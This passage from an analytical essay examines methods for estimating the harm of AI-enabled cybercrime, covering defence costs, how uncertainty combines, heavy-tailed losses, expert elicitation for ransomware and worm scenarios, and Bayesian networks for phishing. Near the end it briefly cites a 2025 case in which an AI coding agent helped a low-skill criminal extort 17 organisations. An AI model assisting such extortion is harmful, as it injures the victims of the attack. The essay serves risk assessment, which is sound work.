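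That share would require between 1.2 and 1.5 fake victims for every genuine one. The Southeast Asian compounds hold about 47 million conversations a year, as estimated earlier, so defenders would have to hold at least 57 million more. Software might manage that. However, scammers' success rate with genuine victims stays near 50% across most of the model's range, so fake victims do little to protect the people scammers still reach. They reduce harm mainly by using up scammers' time and accounts. A scammer with cheap AI has plenty of time, so the main constraint is accounts, which the model assumes scammers cannot replace during a campaign.

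### When defence spending is itself a harm

Better defences cost money, so a fall in victims' losses overstates the benefit. In the earlier example, AI tripled the threat, and the defenders' reaction held losses to $130 million instead of $185 million. If the extra defences cost $30 million, they were worth buying, because they prevented $55 million in losses. But the total cost of the increased threat is $98 million: $68 million in additional losses and $30 million in spending on defences. Counting only the losses would understate that total by almost a third.

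Whether to include defence spending depends on the question. An estimate of how much worse off society is because of AI should include only the defence spending that AI causes. Most of the roughly $100 billion in GovAI's worldwide estimate would belong to the baseline, since firms were buying security software long before criminals used chatbots. An estimate of what criminals take from their victims should exclude defence spending. So should a comparison with a legal limit on the damage from one incident, although the cost of cleaning up after that incident still counts.

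Some spending is hard to attribute to attacks, and some is easy to count twice. Backups also protect against fires and mistakes, so only part of their cost is due to attackers. A firm that buys new equipment after an attack may report it as a recovery cost, and a survey of security budgets may then count it again. Insurance premiums pay for claims, so adding all premiums to all losses counts the insured losses twice.

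The largest burdens of defence may never appear in a budget. A bank that holds every large transfer for a day delays thousands of honest customers to stop a few thefts, and people who no longer answer calls from unknown numbers will miss some from their doctor. If AI-assisted fraud causes these delays and missed calls, they are part of its harm even in a year when nobody loses money.

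## How uncertainty in each term adds up in the total

For ransomware against mid-sized firms, the simulated experts' estimates for the AI of October 2025 gave a yearly total between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion. The high end is about 200 times the low end, although none of the four terms behind the total varies by more than a factor of 35. Knowing how the terms combine helps an analyst see why the range is so wide and which term is most worth measuring better.

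### Why the spreads don't simply multiply

Multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, gives far too wide a range for the total. For the ransomware estimates, the top of that range is about 29,000 times the bottom. The total comes near the top only if all four terms are near their high ends at once. If the terms are independent, the chance that all four exceed their 95th percentiles is one in 160,000.

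Logarithms give a better answer. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the variance of a sum of independent quantities (variance is the average squared distance from the mean) is the sum of their variances. If each term is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the logarithm of its spread is a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, so the squares of the log spreads add up too:

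(log of total's spread)<sup>2</sup> = sum of (log of each term's spread)<sup>2</sup>

The forum post *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations* gives an example with three terms that each have a spread of 100. Their product has a spread of about 2,900, rather than the million that multiplying the spreads would give. *Combining uncertainty components*, guidance for laboratories from the US standards institute NIST, adds variances in a similar way but without logarithms. It approximates the formula as a straight line, which works for small measurement errors but not for a number of gangs that could be 4 or 58.

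Murray and colleagues publish percentiles for every term and calculated their total by simulation, so the rule can be checked against that total. The calculations below are approximate because they use only the published percentiles, and they use recovery cost in place of the whole loss per success.

| Term | 5th to 95th percentile | Spread | Squared log (base 10) of spread | Total's spread if this term were known exactly |
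|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 3.7 to 57.8 | 15.6 | 1.42 | 93 |
| Attempts per operator per year | 71 to 588 | 8.3 | 0.85 | 129 |
| Success rate | 0.44% to 15.1% | 34 | 2.36 | 52 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million to $1.84 million | 6.6 | 0.67 | 142 |

The squared logs add up to 5.30. The square root of that is 2.30, and 10<sup>2.30</sup> is 200, against 199 in the simulation.

The rule matches the simulation this closely partly by luck. The success rate in the table includes the step of getting the victim to pay, which the 6.4% baseline leaves out, so the two figures are not comparable. Recovery costs arise whether or not the firm pays, so the payment step does not apply to them. Without that step, the success rate's spread would be closer to 25, and the rule would give about 160 for the total. For ransoms alone, the rule gives 193, while the simulation gave 287. The rule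 can be off by a third, but it is still accurate enough to distinguish a 200-fold range from a 20-fold one.

### Where better evidence would narrow the range

The success rate accounts for about 45% of the total's log variance, more than any other term. Even if a trial measured it exactly, the total would still span a factor of about 50. That factor would be nearly 90 with the baseline ranges for the other three terms, which include 1 to 40 gangs.

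The first improvements in measuring a term narrow the total the most. Reducing the success rate's spread from 34 to 6 would cut the total's spread from 200 to about 76, while removing all remaining uncertainty in the success rate would cut it only to 52. To get the total's spread within a factor of ten, an analyst would need to narrow all four terms to spreads of about 3 each, and nobody has come near that for the number of gangs.

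The same rule applies within the success rate. Four steps account for about 95% of its log variance: running the gang's software, entering the network, gaining administrator rights and getting paid. The other six uncertain steps add little because their ranges are narrow. A better test of whether AI helps gangs to gather or copy data would therefore barely reduce the uncertainty in this estimate. In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to direct testing towards the largest sources of uncertainty.

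### The average lies far above the typical value

Suppose two terms are each independently as likely to be a tenth of the analyst's best guess as ten times it. Their product is then a hundredth of the best guess a quarter of the time, equal to it half the time, and 100 times it a quarter of the time. The median is the best guess, but the average is about 25 times as large because the high outcomes add far more dollars than the equally likely low ones remove.

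For a lognormal total, the ratio of the mean to the median depends only on the spread. With a spread of 200, the mean is about 3.7 times the median. If the simulated ransomware total were lognormal, its median would be about $124 million and its mean about $450 million. The actual mean is probably lower, because the curves that Murray and colleagues fitted have upper limits, which a lognormal lacks. The most likely value of the simulated total is $103 million, whereas multiplying the terms' most likely values, as in the worked model earlier, gives about $260 million.

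If the terms are independent, multiplying their averages gives the correct average for the total. But experts seldom supply averages. Murray and colleagues cite research showing that people asked for a central value tend to give the most likely one, and they warn that combining such values directly is statistically unsound.

A total calculated from correct averages can hide how widely the possible totals vary. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows this with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate how many detectable civilisations our galaxy contains. A simplified version in the paper multiplies nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, to get the chance of intelligent life arising at a star. Using 0.1 for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion, or about 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars, which makes an empty galaxy look almost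 impossible. But when the factors were drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. Recombining published guesses for the real equation gave a median of 100 civilisations and a mean of 53 million.

Aggregate harm is less uncertain than that, but its distribution is skewed in the same way. Under the lognormal approximation, the ransomware total has a nearly four in five chance of falling below its mean, and the top 5% of draws account for almost half of that mean. An official who budgets for the expected harm will probably set aside too much, and occasionally several times too little. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to hear the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. Under this approximation, the chance that it exceeds $1 billion a year is about one in ten.

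### What experts disagree about

The success rate is the most uncertain term in the table, although the human experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, increasingly so for more capable AI. This may be partly because the table uses the simulated panel. But the success rate is also a product of ten uncertain steps, so modest doubts about each would build up with either panel. A range of probabilities can also span a large ratio if its low end is small. The simulated range for running the gang's software, 10% to 92%, cannot get much wider in percentage points, and it makes a ninefold difference in harm.

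Disagreement between experts widens the range of the total because each draw in the simulation comes from one expert. If one expert expects 10 to 20 gangs and another expects 100 to 200, each range spans about a factor of 2, but the combined range runs from roughly 10 to 200.

The experts' own ranges were an uneven guide to how wrong they might be. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts who stood far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as someone who knows that colleagues disagree arguably should. They scored this with a correlation, where 1 would mean that width and distance always rose together. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts were evidently far from their colleagues and sure of themselves anyway. (The group could also be wrong together, which this check would not reveal.)

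The simulated panel was less uncertain than the human one, especially about more capable AI. The human panel's total was so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile, and its tail grew heavier as the imagined AI became more capable. The simulated panel showed no such pattern, and its tail was lightest for the AI of October 2025. Since the 200-fold spread comes from the simulated panel, it is probably too narrow even as a summary of what experts believe.

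### A sensitivity index that ranks the terms differently

Murray and colleagues used Borgonovo's delta index to measure how much each term contributes to the uncertainty, and concluded that all four contribute similarly. But the log-variance shares look quite uneven, with 45% for the success rate and 13% for recovery cost.

To calculate the index, an analyst fixes one term at some value, redraws the probability curve for the total, and measures how far the new curve departs from the old one. The index is half the area between the two curves, averaged over the values the term can take:

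δ = ½ × average over x of ∫ |f(y) − f(y given x)| dy

Here f(y) is the curve for the total and x is the value of the fixed term. An index of 0 means that fixing the term changes nothing, and the maximum is 1.

Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) point out in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* that taking the logarithm of the total leaves delta unchanged but can greatly change shares of variance. So the logarithms don't explain the difference between the two results. Delta responds to any change in the curve's shape, and it tends to show smaller differences in importance between terms. In a model of how strongly metals resist deformation, one input explained about 70% of the variance by itself, and the next two explained about 10% and 5%. The three inputs' delta values were closer together, and the third input ranked above the second.

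Something similar would happen here. For a lognormal total with independent terms, a 45% share of log variance corresponds to a delta of about 0.28, and a 13% share to about 0.12. The larger share is about three and a half times the smaller, but the larger delta is only a little over twice the smaller. Drawing all the terms from a single expert probably makes the deltas more even still, because an unusually high number of gangs suggests that the draw came from a pessimistic expert, so fixing that term also gives information about the others.

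The log-variance share is more useful for deciding what to measure next because it shows directly how much measuring a term would narrow the range. Unlike delta, it requires the terms to be independent. Murray and colleagues base their conclusion partly on the finding that no single term explains the total's distribution, but that would be true even if one term mattered much more than the rest.

### Terms that rise and fall together

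If two terms are correlated, the rule also includes twice the product of their correlation and their two log spreads. Suppose the logarithms of the number of operators and the success rate have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both depend on how good criminals' software is. The total's spread then grows from 200 to about 470. With a correlation of −0.5, it falls to about 73. If the logarithms of all four terms were perfectly positively correlated, the spread would be 29,000, the same as the spread from multiplying the extremes.

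Some links between terms come from how an analyst built the estimate. One of the baseline figures for attempts is the number of successful attacks divided by an assumed success rate. If that rate was too low, the number of attempts came out too high by the same factor, and the two errors cancel when the formula multiplies the terms. A simulation that draws both terms independently misses this cancellation and produces too wide a range. Links between operators and profits, or between losses and defences, need the kind of reaction model described earlier.

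### Losses dominated by a few disasters

The range for recovery cost covers uncertainty in the average loss. Individual losses vary far more, and a few very large ones can determine the average. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), based on publicly reported security incidents, found a median loss of $603,000 and a mean of $14 million, 23 times the median, for 2015 to 2024. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), the mean was about 160 times the median and larger than 90% of individual losses.

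This casts some doubt on the ransomware model's $815,000 per success. For firms with revenue below $100 million, the Cyentia Institute reports a median loss of $357,000 and a 95th percentile of $9.1 million. The top 5% of losses alone must therefore add at least $455,000 to the average. A lognormal curve through those two points has a mean of about $2.5 million, above the simulated range for recovery cost. The figures cover all kinds of incident, and expensive ones are more likely to become public, so $2.5 million is probably too high for this scenario. But an expert who pictures a typical attack can easily leave out the rare one that costs $20 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people find such tails hard to estimate intuitively and suggest modelling them separately.

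Sometimes the average loss may not settle. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) concluded that cyber losses between 2008 and 2020 were mostly of the "infinite mean type". With such losses, the average keeps climbing as records accumulate, because eventually one loss outweighs all the earlier ones. Real losses can't exceed the world's wealth, so the average is finite, but its value depends on the ceiling the analyst assumes. The rule for adding log spreads can still give a rough range, but the analyst can no longer use the spread to work out how far the mean lies above the median.

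Attacks that hit many organisations at once raise the same problem. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, 2026) used a language model to find more than 150 multi-victim events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. The number of victims per event fitted a power law, with events ten times as large being about 5.5 times as rare. Because size grows faster than rarity, each tenfold increase in size adds more expected harm than the one before.

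By their extrapolation, an event the size of the 2023 MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, would occur about every four years. At their rounded-up cost of $2 billion, the expected loss from such events is roughly $0.5 billion a year. An event 100 times as large would cost $200 billion and occur about every 206 years, for an expected loss of roughly $1 billion a year. Events larger than any on record would thus account for more expected loss than those in the records.

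The 206-year estimate is extremely uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years when Henderson and colleagues resampled their data. They also could not rule out a lognormal distribution, under which giant events would be much rarer. One of the four largest events, the CrowdStrike outage, came from a faulty software update, so these frequencies include events that were not attacks.

### Harm that no draw includes

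A simulation covers only the scenarios built into it, however many draws it makes. The ransomware range leaves out gangs that use stolen passwords instead of unpatched software, and all nine scenarios together leave out most kinds of fraud. The 95th percentile is therefore the upper end of the range for the modelled attack only, and the corresponding figure for all cybercrime must be higher.

Omitting a type of attack makes the estimate of total harm too low. An analyst who overlooks an existing type could later find it in crime statistics and add it, but there are no statistics for attacks that AI makes possible for the first time. Murray and colleagues say that such threats would require a different modelling approach. Omissions affect uplift more than the baseline, because new kinds of attack may add a great deal to the harm with AI but add nothing to the baseline.

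Adding more scenarios may not make the sum more reliable. If their errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the sum would have a smaller relative spread than its parts. But the same language model supplied the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios. If it underestimates how many criminals will take up AI, it probably does so in all eight, and the sum will look more precise without being more accurate.

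### When an uplift ratio is firmer than a total

Dividing the harm with AI by the baseline harm can remove much of the uncertainty. An analyst may not know whether there are 1 or 40 gangs, but have good reason to think that AI increases their number by 10% to 40%. The unknown starting number appears in both totals, so it cancels. The result is a product of four ratios, one for each term. If each ratio has a spread of 2 and they are independent, their product has a spread of only 4. A central estimate that AI multiplies harm by 2.5 would then range from 1.25 to 5, even though either total could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

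An error cancels out of the ratio only if it affects both totals. By the log-variance rule, the baseline ranges give a total with a spread of about 160, compared with 200 for the AI of October 2025. If the errors in the two totals were unrelated, the ratio would have a spread of about 1,500. The experts in the ransomware study saw the baseline values before answering, so their errors in the two totals are somewhat correlated. However, the simulated panel often ignored the width of the baseline ranges, which contributed to the apparent falls in harm described earlier.

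Murray and colleagues calculate the error bars around their uplift ratios by dividing the middle half of the range for the total with AI by a single baseline average. The bars therefore include uncertainty about the total with AI but not about the baseline, so they do not show how much uncertainty cancels in the ratio. Asking each expert directly how many times more gangs there would be with AI, and multiplying those answers, would give a range for the ratio itself.

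A ratio also doesn't help when the baseline is close to zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. Nobody is thought to do this now, so the number of operators and the number of attempts both start at zero, and any increase is infinitely large in relative terms. The analyst still has to estimate the absolute numbers.

Even for familiar crimes, people can disagree about the ratio as much as about the total. For ransomware, the human experts' estimates of uplift were in some cases ten or more times the simulated ones. Taking a ratio doesn't remove that difference, because it concerns what AI does. A dollar figure also requires multiplying the ratio by the baseline, which brings back the baseline's uncertainty. A rise of exactly 20% in worldwide cybercrime would mean an extra $20 billion a year at the bottom of GovAI's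 interval for existing damage and $200 billion at the top.

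## Estimating the total from its parts or asking experts for it directly

A simulation measures the uncertainty within a formula but can't show whether the formula is wrong. Another approach is to skip the formula and ask experts how much total damage they expect. Fabien Roger, who had pressed the SaferAI team about feedback between terms, thinks this would give better estimates.

### The case for each method

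An expert asked directly for the total damage can consider anything that seems important, including factors that no formula includes. Roger's examples include attacks that only AI makes possible and companies using AI to find flaws in their own software. He thinks this advantage is clearest when experts know an AI system well, because benchmark scores capture little of that knowledge. He would still like experts to explain their answers, with explicit models if they wish, so that others can check the reasoning.

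The SaferAI team replied that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. Experts had interpreted even those questions differently, and the team feared that if asked a single broad question, each would picture a different scenario. One might imagine a few gangs attacking mid-sized firms and another a wave of newcomers attacking anyone, so their totals would differ even if they agreed about AI. The team also wanted to know where the harm comes from, because a total of $500 million, for example, doesn't show whether to worry more about new gangs or about a higher success rate.

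The team added that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Roger thought this was a bad reason to prefer them. Five experts might agree on every term, with the terms multiplying to $260 million, while their direct estimates of the total run from $50 million to $5 billion. They must then disagree with the formula, and publishing only the $260 million would hide that disagreement. The team answered that the experts might instead have different scenarios in mind. It conceded that averaging over different readings of the question could itself be useful, as it can be with crowds of forecasters, and that it had not tested this.

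The team has not compared the two methods on its own models either. Questioning human experts about the one ransomware scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. The team hopes to use direct estimates to check the detailed ones in future.

### When splitting an estimate helps

Older research gives some support to both methods. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two published studies in which people estimated quantities either directly or by estimating factors and multiplying them. Using factors improved accuracy for nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not for six others. The yearly cost of a type of crime seems closer to the first group. But using factors probably helps because people know more about the parts than about the whole, which is doubtful for ransomware, where even the number of gangs is largely a guess.

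According to *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, estimates made by multiplying parts together are especially sensitive to errors that the parts share. In the ransomware model, an expert who underestimates each of the nine uncertain stages by 10% will underestimate the success rate by 61%.

### Computer worms, estimated both ways

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, GovAI researchers Halstead and Righetti (2026) applied both methods to worms, which are malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. They studied worms that lock or destroy data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya. They estimate that in 2017 WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. The main obstacle to making such a worm is getting a top-grade break-in tool, which few attackers other than leading states can build.

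Halstead and Righetti asked how much expected damage would rise if AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers to build these tools with three months of full-time work. They assumed that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards.

Their model sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the strongest states, on the RAND scale that the SaferAI team also used. For each class it multiplies capability (the chance that the class could make a worm within a year) by willingness (the chance that at least one member would release it if able). If the results for the five classes are p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>5</sub>, then

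expected damage = (1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − p<sub>5</sub>)) × damage per attack.

The part in the outer brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. The model covers only the first major worm of the year, because that attack could lead either to better defences or to imitators. Halstead and Righetti chose the damage estimate themselves, at $1 billion to $150 billion.

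For capability and willingness, they also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July and August 2025, 21 people answered questions about both the parts and the total. In December 2025 and January 2026, 17 people, only four of them experts, answered questions about the parts again, for a full year instead of three months.

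With these inputs, the model implied that AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage. The direct questions, which concerned 2026, gave these median answers:

| Direct question | Experts, without and with the AI | Superforecasters, without and with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that causes at least $10 billion in damage | about 12%, then 41% | about 5%, then 15% |
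| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion, then $67 billion | $10 billion, then $33 billion |

These answers imply that the AI would raise the risk roughly three- to fivefold. In dollars, the increase in the second row is $52 billion for the experts and $23 billion for the superforecasters, far more than in the model. The baselines in that row also look too high. Averaged over the years since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya together caused less than $1 billion in damage a year, and Halstead and Righetti consider baselines ten times that figure implausible.

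The way respondents built up those totals may explain the excess. They gave a probability for each of several ranges of damage. The survey multiplied each probability by the damage and added the results, and respondents could then adjust the sum. For a scenario without the AI, the median expert gave a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which adds about $5 billion a year if we use the middle of that range. A 20% chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion adds only about $0.1 billion. Few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance by intuition, but answering 0.01% for the top range would have removed most of the $5 billion.

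Halstead and Righetti also converted the first row into dollars, which gave baselines of $2.4 billion for the experts and about $1 billion for the superforecasters. If these baselines rise by the same factors as the probabilities, the increases are about $6 billion and $2 billion, both within the model's range. But the conversion relies on the researchers' own assumption that a worm of this size causes $10 billion to $100 billion in damage. They also chose the damage figure in the model, so the agreement between the survey and the model comes only partly from the respondents' answers.

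### Similar totals from different attackers

The respondents and the two researchers agreed that, for every class of attacker, the break-in tool is harder to make than the rest of a worm. They also agreed that amateurs are the most willing to release a worm and the strongest states the least willing. They disagreed about the attackers in between. The researchers put the chance that at least one criminal team of ten would be willing at 4%, the median expert at 60% and the median superforecaster at 90%. Some experts gave second-tier states a 1–5% chance of being able to build the tool, while several others put it above 50%.

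Multiplying the published medians gives a rough yearly chance of an attack without further progress in AI.

| Attacker | Researchers | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hackers | under 0.1% | about 0% | under 0.1% |
| Criminal team of ten | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 11% |
| State team of 100 | 1.3% | 8% | 12% |
| State team of 1,000 | 2.9% | 32% | 5% |
| At least one of these | 4% | 38% | 26% |

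Multiplying medians does not generally give the median of the products, and the expert estimates come from four people. Still, the totals differ by a factor of nine, so the groups can disagree substantially even though Halstead and Righetti find that they mostly agree to within an order of magnitude. Most of the risk in the experts' estimates comes from the strongest states, while most of the risk in the superforecasters' estimates comes from criminals and second-tier states. Those threats call for different defences, and asking only for the total would not have revealed the difference.

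The model also supports Roger's side, because its result depends heavily on treating all hackers in a class as equally capable, a choice that no respondent made. The researchers gave moderately skilled hackers an 8% chance of managing the rest of the work once they had the tool, which the model treats as an 8% chance that all of them can. Multiplying this by the scenario's 25% and the researchers' 85% for willingness gives a 1.7% chance of an attack each year.

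The 25% and the 8% could instead be read as shares of individual hackers. The survey estimates that there are at least 10,000 moderately skilled hackers, so at least 200 could make a worm. If each of those 200 independently had just a 1% chance of being willing, the chance of at least one attack would be 87%. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better. Respondents who explained their direct answers did mention the number of such hackers, the kind of consideration Roger expects a fixed formula to miss.

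### Forecasts that AI overtook

In the summer of 2025, respondents also forecast when AI would reach the level in the scenario. The median expert said 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster said 2029 or 2030 (the report gives both years in each case). In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos. Mythos produced working exploits 181 times on a set of flaws for which an earlier Claude model had produced them twice in several hundred attempts.

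Halstead and Righetti did not think the scenario's threshold had been met, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards. But they could not rule out that such a version would meet it, and they describe the forecasts as conservative. The damage estimates were conditional on the AI's ability, so an error about timing doesn't make them wrong. But it shows that a group with good forecasting records can be wrong about AI by years, however the question is worded.

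### Agreement among people who read the same report

The agreement between the two methods is evidence that the respondents were consistent, but only weak evidence that they were right. Both methods drew on much the same people, all of whom had received the same 16-page version of the report. That version left out the researchers' own probabilities but gave everyone the same background. If that background made worms seem easier to launch than they are, the model and the direct estimates would both be too high and would still agree.

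The researchers' figures aren't independent of the survey either. Halstead and Righetti moved their estimates towards the respondents' answers where the evidence on capability was ambiguous. Some of the experts had also commented on drafts of the report.

Forecasts are still worth checking for consistency, because people often contradict themselves. In an experiment reported in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), participants forecast directly whether an adversary would act and then judged the parts of the adversary's decision separately. The two agreed in 70.2% of cases, but nearly 64% of participants were inconsistent at least once. Letting them revise their answers helped only a little.

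Group medians can hide contradictions between people's direct estimates and the totals implied by their estimates of the parts. If three people directly estimate a risk at 5%, 10% and 40%, and their estimates of the parts imply 40%, 10% and 5% in the same order, both medians are 10%, even though the first and third person's two figures differ by a factor of eight.

In the worm survey, even the medians are only loosely consistent with each other. If damage follows a lognormal curve over the researchers' range of $1 billion to $150 billion, about 55% of worms would cause at least $10 billion. The table of attackers implies a yearly chance of such a worm of about 21% for the experts and 14% for the superforecasters, compared with the 12% and 5% they gave directly. Some of the gap may come from the five months between the two rounds and the loss of half the experts. A fairer comparison would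 randomly assign people to either method and question both groups at the same time.

### Phishing as a network of causes

A model whose parts depend on one another can include some of the considerations that Roger wants to include. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks for this purpose. In a Bayesian network, each variable has a set of possible states, and arrows run from causes to effects. Each state of an effect has a probability for every combination of its causes' states. The SaferAI models are also Bayesian networks, but they treat their main terms as independent.

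Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their example. The variables on the attacker's side include how well AI writes, how well it tailors messages to their targets and how much of the campaign it automates, while those on the defender's side include email filters. The network's final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email, so it stops even earlier than phishing trials that measure click rates.

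The diagram is illustrative and has no measured probabilities, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 40% of phishing emails are of expert quality. Experts think employees open 10% of those and 8% of the rest, which makes 8.8% overall. To combine this judgement with data, the analyst treats it as the result of an imaginary trial, using a larger trial when the experts are more confident. If their 10% counts as 5 openings in 50 emails, and a real trial finds 30 openings in 100 expert-quality emails, the updated rate is 35 in 150, or 23%. The network then recalculates everything that depends on this rate, and the overall opening rate rises to 14%.

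The same trial would matter less if the experts were more confident. If their judgement counted as 500 emails, the updated rate would be only 13%. An analyst who overrates the experts can therefore produce a network that barely changes with new evidence.

The network also gives the probability of a cause given its effect. After the first update, an email that an employee has opened has a 66% chance of being expert quality, up from 40% for emails in general. Jackson and colleagues suggest using this kind of reasoning to find which combinations of causes would raise the risk to a level that society considers intolerable.

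Linking the parts in a network makes a model more realistic but requires many more estimates. A variable with four causes, each rated low, medium or high, needs a separate set of probabilities for each of 81 combinations. Halstead and Righetti argue for simple models partly because every added term gives researchers another choice that outsiders find hard to check. A network also includes only the causes that somebody thought to draw, so it can't replace asking experts an open question about the total. Jackson and colleagues add that analysts must keep revising the diagram as well as the numbers, and that there is still no standard method for turning tests of AI systems into probabilities.

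### Scoring either method against what happens

The worm forecasts are almost impossible to check against the events of 2026 because neither scenario's assumption came true. The baseline assumed that AI would stop improving, but it kept improving. The other scenario assumed that a study at the end of 2025 would find AI able to help moderately skilled hackers build the tools, but the best models were still weak at this then.

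Even unconditional forecasts of such rare events take a long time to test. Suppose one group puts the yearly chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage at 12% and another puts it at 5%. Ten years without such a worm would favour the lower figure by only about two to one.

Researchers could test the two methods faster on common crimes. They could ask half of a group of experts for next year's total ransom payments, and the other half for the number of attacks, the share of victims who pay and the average payment, which multiply to give a total. A year later they would compare both totals with the figure from companies that trace cryptocurrency. They should measure errors as ratios, so that estimates of $400 million and $1.6 billion are equally far from a true total of $800 million. One result could be luck, so the test would need perhaps 20 questions, and the experts' 90% ranges should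 contain about 18 of the answers. If a multiplied total was wrong, records of the parts might show which estimate was at fault, which a direct estimate could not do.

Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a network on past incidents. One candidate is a 2025 campaign in which a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations. The tester would enter only what was known beforehand and check whether the network predicts the attack. The test would also need to include periods without attacks, because otherwise a network that always predicts an attack would pass.

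These tests would score estimates of the total harm, not the uplift from AI, since nobody can observe the same year without AI. Conditional forecasts could come closer to testing estimates of the uplift. Experts would estimate next year's losses at several levels of AI ability, as SaferAI's experts did for five levels, and the organisers would score only the estimates for the level AI reached. After several years at different levels, the scores would begin to show whether the experts had judged the effect of better AI correctly, provided they had also allowed for everything else that changed.
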